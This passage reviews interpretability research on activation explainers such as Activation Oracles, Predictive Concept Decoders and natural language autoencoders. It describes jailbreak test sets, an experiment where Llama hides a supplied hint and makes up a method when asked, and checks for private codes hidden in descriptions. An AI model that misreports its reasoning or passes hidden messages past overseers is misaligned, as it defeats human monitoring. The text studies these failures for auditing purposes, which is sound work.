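SynthSys still needs a language model to interpret the target's replies. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* comes closer to pure measurement in two of its three tasks.

In the first task, the explainer receives the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature at its embedding layer and has to say what kind of input activates the feature. In the second, the researchers replace one of the target's activations and the explainer has to predict what the target will output. The third uses multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B", and the explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

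| Training data | What researchers measure | What a labelling model adds |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSys | The target's replies | The assumption behind each reply, and the questions and answers |
| Feature descriptions | The texts that activate the feature | The description |
| Activation patching | The next token after the patch | Nothing |
| Hint removal | The answer without the hint | Nothing |

The feature labels come from Neuronpedia, a public database, and some are poor. One feature responds to phrases like "rather than", but its label mentions computational and algorithmic processes. The trained explainer described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", which is better than the label it was graded against. When the researchers checked 100 answers that had scored zero, they blamed bad or ambiguous labels for about 44 and the explainer for about 27.

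They therefore also use a score that doesn't depend on the label. A simulator model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100. On new features of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained explainer scored 45.1, Neuronpedia's labels 43.3, and untrained SelfIE 36.4.

The explainer was trained only on features, but it also worked on ordinary activations, where it scored 49.7. SelfIE, which uses an untrained model, scored only 6.4 points lower, at 43.3, with the best of five injection scales.

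### One patch, from intervention to score

Suppose the prompt $x$ is "Paris is the capital of", followed by an instruction to answer with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or unknown. Llama 3.1 8B answers "France". The researchers also run a second prompt $x'$, which has "Rome" in place of "Paris", and save the activations at "Rome". They divide Llama's 32 layers into four blocks and average the saved activations over one of them, say the first eight layers:

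$$v = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{\ell=0}^{7} h_{\ell,\,\text{Rome}}(x')$$

They run the Paris prompt again, write $v$ over the activation at "Paris" in each of those eight layers, and record the most likely next token. This token determines the training label, so labelling requires no interpretation. If the token is now "Italy", the label is "the most likely output would change to Italy". If it is still "France", the label is that the output would remain unchanged from France.

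The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the vector $v$, the layers and the token. It doesn't see the Rome prompt, so it has to get "Rome" or "Italy" from $v$. If the patched output really was "Italy", its answer is scored like this:

| Explainer's answer | Whether the output changes | Resulting output | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would change to Italy | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| Would change to Spain | Correct | Wrong | No |
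| Would remain France | Wrong | Wrong | No |

An explainer can predict the effects of some patches without reading $v$ closely. In Llama's test set, patching the last token of the subject in the first eight layers changed the output in 449 of 478 cases. The dataset was balanced to limit such shortcuts, but some remain.

### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

The paper's main claim is that models have privileged access to their own internals, so that a model trained to explain itself does better than a different model trained to explain it. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same experimental results from one target, then repeated the comparison with the other model as the target. These are the exact-match scores:

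| Target | Explainer | Activation patching | Hint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

For both target models, the best explainer is a copy of the target itself, so the result can't simply be due to one model being better at explaining. It doesn't show what gives the copy its advantage.

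For feature descriptions, the advantage seems to come from a shared activation format rather than self-knowledge. Llama 3 8B, whose activations are almost identical to those of Llama 3.1 8B, explained that model's features as well as a copy of it did. Qwen's activations have almost no similarity to Llama's, and Qwen scored 21.1 on ordinary activations, compared with 49.7 for the copy. Llama 3.1 70B is far more capable, but it scored only 12.6 with a randomly initialised mapping between the two Llama models' vectors. Starting from a mapping that already aligned them raised this to 33.8. The researchers suggest that similarity between activations predicts how good an explainer will be.

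On the patching task, much of the advantage of using a copy of the target as the explainer must come from something in the copy's weights, perhaps information about which facts the target is confident about. Qwen scored 64.0% when trained to explain its own patches with $v$, and 59.9% when trained without it. Llama scored 54.1% on Qwen's patches with $v$, so more than half of Qwen's lead remains without the activation. Llama likewise scored 45.2% on its own patches without $v$, compared with 41.7% for Qwen with it. The activation does add a few points, but the result is weak support for the idea that the explainer reads its own activations.

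Hint removal involves no injected activation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would say without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. This gives it an advantage over Llama that requires no insight into why the hint worked. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model in an earlier experiment could have been simulating its own processing in this way. They accept that this is privileged access, but they reserve the stronger sense of "introspection" for a model that represents its own internal states as such. They also show that a label computed from a model's activations can be predictable from the input alone. In one experiment, simple classifiers that saw only the words predicted such labels as well as the models did.

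Later results on privileged access conflict. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from models' replies to realistic prompts, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour remained. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. The same two models did show this advantage with hints, and the researchers don't know why the results differ.

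By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own written explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation swapped in from a different family of models that had given the same answer. This was true even for Gemma 3 models, which don't have a separate reasoning trace to draw on.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests what happens when a model's behaviour changes while it learns to explain itself. At each training step, the researchers regenerated the labels so that a chosen share agreed with how Qwen3-8B currently responded to hints. When at least 70% agreed, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or below, they fitted neither. Self-explanation training can apparently tolerate only a limited share of wrong labels.

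### Questions without an experiment

Measuring a label requires a good experiment, which is hard to find even for a simple question. To measure what Llama believed about real users, Choi and colleagues needed requests that would reveal a belief without creating one. Asking for a story about the user didn't work, because the main character was almost always female. For gender in the 8B model, they found two suitable requests, one for a Wikipedia infobox and one for an obituary. They found none for the 70B model or for other attributes, so in those cases they used the users' real attributes as labels instead.

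The patching labels are cleaner because the experiment is narrow. The target model completes a simple fact by picking from a short list, and only one token counts. An explainer that predicts the outcome well may still be unable to explain why a model wrote a misleading paragraph.

Where an experiment is possible, the explainer mainly saves effort. Karvonen and colleagues say this of their own task, since anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead. The savings can be large: with 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, the Llama explainer reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the test.

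No experiment can answer in advance many of the questions that auditors care about most, such as whether a model has a goal it would act on only after deployment. An explainer can answer them only by generalising from questions that experiments could settle. The neuron edits are encouraging evidence of such generalisation, since Choi and colleagues' decoder had not trained on anything like them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* recommends checking explanations against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow for questions where no such method exists.

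## Predictive Concept Decoders, trained to predict text through a narrow channel

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, released in the same month as Activation Oracles, Huang, Choi and colleagues at Transluce train a decoder mostly to predict upcoming text. This target is much easier to obtain than measured behaviour, because every web page already contains it. The decoder receives a short list of concepts in place of the activation, so that a person can check what information it had when it answered.

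### From an activation to sixteen concepts

The system has an encoder, which compresses the activation, and a decoder, which receives the compressed version and answers questions about it. For an activation $a$ at one token, the encoder computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)\big)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction that stands for one concept, so $W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b$ gives every concept a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. $W_{\text{emb}}$ then converts the remaining scores into a vector the decoder can take as input. Training sets $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b$ and $W_{\text{emb}}$.

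Here is a made-up example with four concepts, $k = 2$, $b = 0$ and the activation $a = (3, 1)$:

| Concept | Direction in $W_{\text{enc}}$ | Score | After TopK | Vector in $W_{\text{emb}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (0, 1) |
| Law | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Music | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | (1, −1) |
| Sport | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 | (2, 0) |

The decoder receives $a' = 3 \cdot (0, 1) + 4 \cdot (1, -1) = (4, -1)$. The activation was also slightly related to law, but this input doesn't show it, because a score of −50 for law would have produced the same vector.

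The real encoder reads layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. It has 32,768 concepts and keeps 16 of them at each token. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a LoRA adapter, receives $a'$ at layer 0. The design is close to a sparse autoencoder's, except that training does not require $a'$ to resemble $a$.

The encoder does not receive the question. If it did, it could compute the answer itself and signal "yes" with one arbitrary concept and "no" with another, and the list of concepts would not describe the activation. Because it has to compress the activation without the question, it does best by passing on information that is useful for many questions.

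The decoder never receives the original activation, so all its information about the activation comes through the list of concepts. If it did receive the activation, it could answer without using the list, and the list a person inspects would have no bearing on the answer. Because the decoder is a copy of Llama, its answers can still draw on Llama's own knowledge.

### Predicting the next sixteen tokens

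In the pretraining stage, Huang and colleagues cut passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, into three consecutive segments of 16 tokens each. Llama processes the first two, the prefix and the middle. The encoder compresses the activations from the middle, and the decoder has to predict the third segment, the suffix, without seeing the words of the other two. If $s_t$ is the suffix's $t$-th token and $a'_{1:16}$ are the compressed activations, training lowers

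$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p(s_t \mid s_{<t},\, a'_{1:16})$$

The suffix so far acts as the question and the next token as the answer. The next-token prediction loss trains the encoder and decoder together, without labeled data.

The prefix doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect the activations the encoder reads. Suppose the prefix introduces a violinist, the middle says that she walked on stage and raised her arm, and the suffix mentions her bow. The middle's words don't reveal that she plays the violin. But Llama's attention may have carried that fact into the activations, and an encoder that picks it up will help the decoder predict "bow".

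### Web text in place of the model's own output

The pretraining loss trains the decoder to predict the suffix that the page's author wrote, rather than Llama's own continuation. If a page wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia and Llama expects "Canberra", the loss rewards the decoder for predicting "Sydney". This doesn't quite fit Huang and colleagues' description of their method as predicting a model's behaviour from its activations. It also doesn't quite fit the companion post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), in which their co-author Steinhardt says the pretraining uses pairs of activations and outputs.

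The researchers did try the alternative, which is to train the decoder to match the probabilities that Llama assigns to each next token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{16} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{Llama}}(\cdot)\,\|\,p_{\text{decoder}}(\cdot)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. They expected this to help, but the results were similar but slightly worse, because the quality of the concepts stopped improving earlier in training. That comparison covers only how interpretable the concepts are, so it doesn't show which loss produces more truthful answers about Llama.

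Pretraining is therefore best described as predicting text from a model's activations. The labels are objective, since no one had to guess what an activation means, but they come from the web page rather than from Llama's behavior. Llama also learned to predict text, so information that helps predict the page usually helps predict Llama's output. The page and Llama's output differ where Llama is mistaken, biased or trained to have an unusual habit, which are the cases an auditor most wants to find. Like LatentQA's labels, these labels would stay the same if someone trained a hidden goal into Llama.

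A decoder could also reach a low loss here through text inversion, as it could in the context prediction task used to train Activation Oracles. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* lists predicting neighbouring tokens among the few things the released oracles do well, so skill at that task doesn't guarantee good answers to harder questions.

### Unused concepts

Only the 16 concepts that survive TopK contribute to the prediction, so a concept that never makes the top 16 gets no training signal and stays unused. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts ended up this way. The fix is an extra loss. Huang and colleagues track which concepts haven't been active in the last million tokens. For each activation, they take the 500 unused concepts that came closest to it and turn them slightly towards it:

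$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\epsilon}{500} \sum_{i \in I} w_i \cdot a$$

Here $w_i$ is concept $i$'s row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, $I$ is the set of 500 concepts, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. The next time a similar activation appears, these concepts are more likely to reach the top 16. With this loss, over 90% of the concepts stayed in use. Giving all the directions equal length before ranking them failed, as did starting with many active concepts and gradually reducing the number.

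### The plateau near 100 million tokens

To find out whether people could interpret the concepts, the researchers had a model describe each one and scored the descriptions by how well a simulator model could use them to predict the concept's activity. They also measured coverage by checking how well the single best concept could distinguish between two values of a user attribute, such as marital status.

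Both measures rose with more training and began to level off past 100 million tokens. Ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the same text did worse than the new encoder in runs of less than 36 million tokens. In longer runs, the autoencoders with 50 active features per token overtook the encoder, largely because it had stopped improving. Allowing the encoder more active concepts brought at most small gains and made the concepts harder to interpret.

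Sparse autoencoders learn to rebuild the activation, so the researchers built hybrids to test whether the training objective caused the plateau. The hybrids also rebuild the activation, but they are trained to keep Llama's output the same when the rebuilt version replaces the original. They levelled off too, and their coverage fell with more data. This is decent evidence that the objective is part of the problem. The suggested explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that preserving or predicting output is too easy, so the encoder stops learning from it long before it would stop learning from rebuilding the whole vector. For the remaining experiments, the researchers used the encoder trained on 72 million tokens, the best one before the plateau.

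### Fine-tuning and held-out user attributes

A decoder trained only to continue web pages isn't yet good at answering questions, so Huang and colleagues fine-tune it on SynthSys, the dataset of assumptions about users that Llama's replies reveal. This is the only stage where the labels depend on how Llama behaves. They keep the encoder frozen so that its concepts don't change meaning, and they use web text for half the training data to reduce forgetting.

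The decoder learned from 78 of the 80 attributes and then answered multiple-choice questions about the other two, gender and age. The main comparison is with a decoder that has no encoder and receives the raw activations. Both had the same pretraining on FineWeb and the same fine-tuning on SynthSys, so the narrow channel is the only difference. The paper calls the comparison decoder LatentQA after its architecture, but it isn't the one that Pan and colleagues trained.

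With little pretraining, the narrow channel made the decoder much worse than this version of LatentQA. From 36 million tokens onwards, the two were about equal, which is a good result given that the decoder gets at most 16 nonzero scores per token and LatentQA gets 4,096 numbers. Replacing the encoder with the best sparse autoencoder, also frozen, gave poor accuracy. The sparse autoencoder's concepts may be better for a person, but they weren't learned jointly with this decoder.

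The researchers also tried removing the channel after training and giving the decoder raw activations, which it had not been trained on. This helped the version with 18 million tokens of pretraining and hurt those with 36 and 72 million, so the encoder apparently gets better at selecting what to pass on with more pretraining. They didn't compare any of these decoders' answers with Llama's own answers when asked directly about the user.

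### Jailbreaks, a secret hint and injected concepts

Three further tests cover situations the decoder wasn't trained on. In each, the researchers ran the decoder with and without the channel, and compared it with LatentQA and with Llama's own answers to similar questions.

| Test | Against LatentQA | Against asking Llama | Effect of the narrow channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (Dream) | 50% against less than 30% | 50% against less than 30% | The 50% is with the channel |
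| Jailbreaks (3 Words) | Better without the channel | Varies with how Llama is asked | Awareness more than triples without it |
| Secret hint | Slightly better without the channel, worse with it | Much better without the channel | Hurts |
| Injected concepts | Much better | Much better | Almost none after 72 million tokens |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something it normally refuses. The three test sets, 3 Words, Distractors and Dream, each apply one known jailbreak to 50 harmful actions. The decoder receives Llama's activations from the prompt, without the reply, and a question such as "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" GPT-5-mini counts an answer as aware if it explicitly mentions the harmful action. Each method's score comes from the best of three wordings of the question, so all the percentages are somewhat inflated.

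On average, Predictive Concept Decoders did better than both LatentQA and Llama. On 3 Words, awareness only appeared at around 72 million tokens of pretraining. Although the decoder had trained with 16 concepts, passing it 32 generally helped. Passing 64 was sometimes too many.

These results show that the decoder can identify a disguised request, which is useful because Llama often can't do so even when given a transcript. The paper goes too far in interpreting them as the decoder being aware of what Llama is about to do. The harmful action is part of the prompt, so a decoder can pass the test by recovering the request. The researchers also sampled up to ten replies to each prompt until one complied. Activations from the prompt are identical whether Llama then complies or refuses, so the decoder couldn't have predicted which reply was coming. At most it could detect how likely Llama was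 to comply, and the test can't confirm even this, because it includes no prompts that reliably failed.

For the hint test, the researchers asked Llama for each of the 9,950th to 9,999th prime numbers. Llama couldn't give them unaided, but it answered correctly when the prompt supplied the number as a secret shortcut and told it to pretend it had worked out the answer. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever method. The decoders usually revealed the hint. The new decoder without the channel did best, followed closely by LatentQA. The version limited to 16 concepts began to succeed only after 72 million tokens.

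The researchers did establish that Llama relied on the hint, but a decoder could answer without detecting this, because the hint is in the user's message and the decoder receives that message's activations. In one case, LatentQA responded only that the question contained the answer, then gave the number. The paper also doesn't report what the decoders output when there is no hint, so readers can't tell how often they would report a shortcut anyway.

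The third test is the most convincing because the text contains almost no clues to the right answer. It follows an experiment by Lindsey, who injected concepts into Claude Opus 4 and found that the model detected them about 20% of the time. For each of 58 concepts, such as trumpets or Fibonacci, Huang and colleagues subtracted Llama's activations on an unrelated sentence from those on a sentence about the concept. They added the difference to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about anything specific. The new decoder named the concept far more often than LatentQA or Llama, and after 72 million tokens of pretraining it did about as well with the channel as without it.

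The decoder still made mistakes. When the concept was lightning, it mentioned "Aether" and energy, and when the concept was a dog, it described a virtual assistant. But "Hi." doesn't contain any information about trumpets, so the correct answers must come from the activations. However, steering may be unusually easy for decoders to read, as the tests of Activation Oracles suggested.

Sparse autoencoders did better in one part of this test. For each injected concept, the researchers took the 16 closest directions from each dictionary and judged whether their descriptions were relevant. Both dictionaries reliably contained at least one related entry, but the sparse autoencoder's entries were more often directly about the concept. The researchers write that standard sparse autoencoders may still be the best choice for someone who only wants to look up what is in an activation.

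More unexpectedly, the new decoder substantially beat LatentQA on jailbreaks even with its channel removed, when the two have the same architecture, input and training data. The difference is that the new decoder learned from compressed activations. The researchers suspect that the channel made it focus on more specific concepts, though they didn't test this directly. If they are right, a narrow channel can be useful during training even if it is removed afterward.

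### Tracing an answer to its concepts

The channel's main purpose is to let people check the decoder's answers. An auditor can look at the list of concepts passed through the channel, and if nothing there supports a claim, the decoder must have added it. LatentQA leaves no such record between the activation and the answer.

The list of concepts can be long and hard to interpret. With 16 concepts per token, a 20-token request produces up to 320 entries. The automatic descriptions are often rough, and they describe what activates a concept in web text, which may differ from what the decoder has learned to infer from it. In one SynthSys example, Llama assumes that the user is male. The relevant concepts include one for the name "Luis" and one for the token "Jeff" in names of people and places. A reader can guess why these would suggest a man, but only after learning what Llama assumes.

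Huang and colleagues used the list to examine two surprising answers. In the first, Llama had refused 50 harmful requests, usually giving user safety as the reason. When asked whether the assistant was "more concerned about the user or itself", the decoder answered about half the time that Llama was worried about legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts. The researchers call this independent evidence that legal concerns are present in Llama's representations, because the descriptions and the answers come from different procedures.

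The two procedures differ, but both depend on the same concept scores, so some agreement is expected. It also isn't clear what the concept detects. Its description begins with "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts", and requests such as "Give me instructions to build a bomb." end with a full stop, so it may be responding to punctuation. If it does respond to law, that could be because these requests are about crimes. A model that refuses purely to protect people would presumably still represent bombs as illegal. Since the decoder is a copy of Llama, its answer to a leading question may also draw on general knowledge that companies worry about liability.

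Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test why a refusal occurred, but partial tests are possible. Researchers could delete the legal concept from the list and ask again to see whether the decoder's answer depends on it, and suppress the same direction inside Llama to see whether the refusals depend on it. The paper reports neither experiment, nor how often the concept is active on harmless requests. The agreement therefore supports the claim that Llama may represent something related to law, but gives very little support to the claim that Llama refuses because of it.

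The second case is stronger. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. The same objections apply, since 9.11 looks like a date and the question excludes numbers, the most obvious answer. But Meng and colleagues, also at Transluce, had already found that neurons related to dates contribute to this error and that suppressing them corrects it, so the decoder's answer matched a known cause. Without that experiment, the agreement between answers and concepts would look much the same in both cases.

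The channel provides a list to inspect, but it can also make the decoder less accurate. The decoder did much better on 3 Words and the secret hint without the channel.

### Richer channels and later experiments

Steinhardt values sparse lists because people can inspect them, and doesn't claim that they reflect the true structure of a network. He suggests replacing them with something more expressive, such as logical formulas, which unlike lists can show how concepts are related. He also proposes rewarding the system for how well a person, or a language model standing in for one, performs with its help. That would encourage concepts that people can understand, whereas the current training only makes them useful to the decoder. But it would be open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging explanations by how well people perform with them.

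The closest follow-up among work on trained decoders is *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which considers what to pretrain on but doesn't use a narrow channel. It predicts that the largest improvements will come from a better unsupervised task.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) studies a different system, in which a language model's own next-token prediction passes through a layer of concepts. It found a similar drawback, as a matched model without the concepts predicted text better overall, mainly because the concept version often got the grammar right but missed the exact verb. The experiment also included the kind of intervention that the two audits lack. Changing selected concepts greatly affected the score of the correct token, while changing the same number at random had little effect. This shows that the predictions depend on particular concepts, but not that a person would describe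 those concepts correctly.

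## Natural language autoencoders, trained to rebuild the activation from the description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method at Anthropic in May 2026. The company had already used it to audit Claude models before releasing them.

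Unlike LatentQA's labels or upcoming web text, the training signal comes from the target model's own activations, so it changes when the target model changes. But the loss does not require the description to be true, or even in English.

Several entrants to the 2022 ELK contest proposed something similar to natural language autoencoders, and in 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture that they called a Consistency Lens. Chalnev independently trained a smaller autoencoder of this kind at about the same time as Anthropic.

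### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the target. The decoder, called the verbalizer, is prompted to write four or five short pieces of text describing the injected activation. Unlike an Activation Oracle, it doesn't receive a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes its output better evidence, because a question such as "Does the target think the user is Russian?" can suggest an answer to the oracle.

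The length of the injected vector matters, as it did for untrained decoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several lengths and chose the one that made correct descriptions easiest for the verbalizer to learn, relative to randomly reassigned ones. In the open models, the chosen length is around the 75th percentile of activation lengths and much greater than that of a typical word embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

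The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that ends at layer $\ell$, where the activation $h$ came from. It reads only the description. A learned linear map with an offset converts the reconstructor's vector at the last token into $\hat h$, an estimate of $h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so the description only has to convey the activation's direction. Training lowers the average squared error between $h$ and $\hat h$.

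They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here is a made-up example with two activations of two numbers each. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
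|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Mean | | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The FVE is $1 - 0.24/0.5 = 0.52$. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and guessing the average every time would score 0. A middling FVE can result from one good reconstruction and one poor one, as in this example.

### One step of training

Each step works like this:

1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers collect a batch of activations.
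2. The verbalizer writes several different descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor produces an estimate $\hat h$ from each description.
4. Both models update on the same batch.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. It predicts the original activation from the description, and each update moves its weights one step in the direction that reduces the squared error.

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead, with $-\|h - \hat h\|^2$ as the reward, because a gradient can't pass back through the choice of a word. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several descriptions of the same activation. Suppose four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.3, so the update makes the first description more likely and the last one less likely, and has little effect on the other two.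 The reconstructor stays fixed during this update and is used only to compute the reward.

### Why training needs a warm start

Training was unstable when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from unmodified copies of the target model, which can't yet interpret an injected activation. In some of these early runs, the text became garbled while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up. This is direct evidence that two language models can pass information about an activation through text that people can't read.

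The researchers therefore begin with imitation training on the labels that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from text snippets. They prompt Claude to list the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next, the last of which must describe the very end of the snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Most of the snippets resemble web pages because Claude would have been more likely to speculate about the assistant's thoughts if given chats.

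Reconstruction training then adds a penalty for drifting. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, describe it as a penalty toward the warm-started verbalizer, so the full objective is to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward}\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{verbalizer}\,\|\,\text{warm-started verbalizer}\big)$$

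The second term grows as the verbalizer's word choices become less likely under the warm-started version. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set $\beta$ to 0.01 in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. A string of gibberish would be extremely unlikely under the warm-started version, so it is penalized even if the reconstructor can decode it. The penalty presumably does much less to prevent false claims, since the wrong king's name reads about as naturally as the right one.

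At the end of training, the verbalizer still writes in Claude's style, with short paragraphs and bold headings. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result in which a warm start on deliberately implausible descriptions led to nearly the same FVE (0.68 against 0.70).

### How much of the activation survives, and at what cost

The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reconstruction training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount.

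For Gemma-3-27B, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. Karvonen and colleagues used 90 H200-hours to train an oracle on a model more than twice that size.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would produce around 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full.

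An auditor can reuse an NLA on fine-tuned versions of its target. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in FVE on lightly fine-tuned models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies unchanged verbalizers to twelve secret-word models like those used to test Activation Oracles. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, although the verbalizers' training had included neither the secret words nor the fine-tuning.

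Results outside Anthropic vary a lot. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by a developer using the name ceselder, reports a rise from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a self-published experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, started at 0.185 and reached only 0.413.

### Five tests with known answers

Researchers can construct cases where they know some of what an activation contains, though nobody knows all of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such cases in five tests of NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A grader tries to recover the known fact from the descriptions.

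The classification test consists of questions about a text's properties. In the hint test, the target model reads roughly 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the right option or always marks a wrong one, and the description must show which. In other tests, the grader has to pick the text's real continuation or decide whether an assistant gave an answer out of ethical concern.

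Scores improved with reconstruction training on all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA scored 83% after the warm start and 86% after reconstruction training, so nearly all of its ability on this test came from imitating Claude's descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the remaining information may be missing from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy.

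The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests. The targets differ too much for a fair comparison, but this shows that a higher FVE on one model than on another doesn't mean the descriptions are more informative.

A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The tests can therefore show that descriptions improve during training, but not that the descriptions are more useful than the text.

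Another experiment tested whether reconstruction training teaches a general ability to interpret activations. The researchers took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version on LatentQA's questions. All four did better than a copy of Opus with no earlier training on activations. But more reconstruction training didn't reliably help, and the version with only the warm start sometimes did best. Models first trained to reproduce the tokens before an activation were often just as good and took less compute to train. These results give only weak support to the hope expressed in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that NLAs will be a better starting point for oracles.

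### Checks for a hidden code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for the kind of private code the Alignment Research Center had warned about in 2022. They rewrote descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If the information depended on the exact wording or order, this would make the FVE drop sharply.

| Change to the description | Drop in FVE |
|---|---|
| Shuffling its points | Small |
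| Paraphrasing it | Small |
| Translating it into French | Small |
| Rewriting it to be coherent | Substantial |
| Summarising it in two or three sentences | Substantial |

The small drops didn't grow during training, so there is little sign of a code in the wording. The larger drops may have grown, but they came from rewrites that also delete content. The summary cuts most of the text, and the coherence rewrite removes claims that contradict each other.

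These checks can't detect a code in the choice of content. If the verbalizer always named a particular wrong company when describing passages about online maps, a French translation would keep the name, and the reconstructor could still use it. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports results that would fit this. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in a description with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while replacing its themes and style lowered it by 0.072. On Anthropic's released NLAs, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103. The specific details had the larger effect even though about 90% of the specific claims made by the paper's own NLA had no support in the text.

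Even without a private code, a wrong name may help because it is close to the right one. Any reader would find it informative that a passage mentions some Korean king. Swapping in a new name also adds misleading information, which would lower the FVE with or without a private code. One way to separate these possibilities is to use a second reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer and so can't have learned a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores descriptions with both kinds of reconstructor.

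### Writing that gets worse

Training didn't reward good writing, and the quality of the writing declined steadily. Lek and colleagues give an example from an NLA for a Qwen model. The source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly reports that the text gives someone's real name, but then calls him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in a single sentence.

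Two of the three wrong surnames sound a bit like "Grizzell". Several bad guesses may together convey more about the activation than one would, even though they contradict each other. That could explain why removing contradictions lowers the FVE and why training doesn't remove them.

Part of the decline may come from using the logarithm of the squared error in the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues originally took the logarithm to limit the effect of a few unusually long activations in Gemma, but they now scale all activations to the same length, so it is no longer needed for that. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower and scores on the hint test were slightly lower, but the writing was much better at the same FVE.

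### The confabulation study

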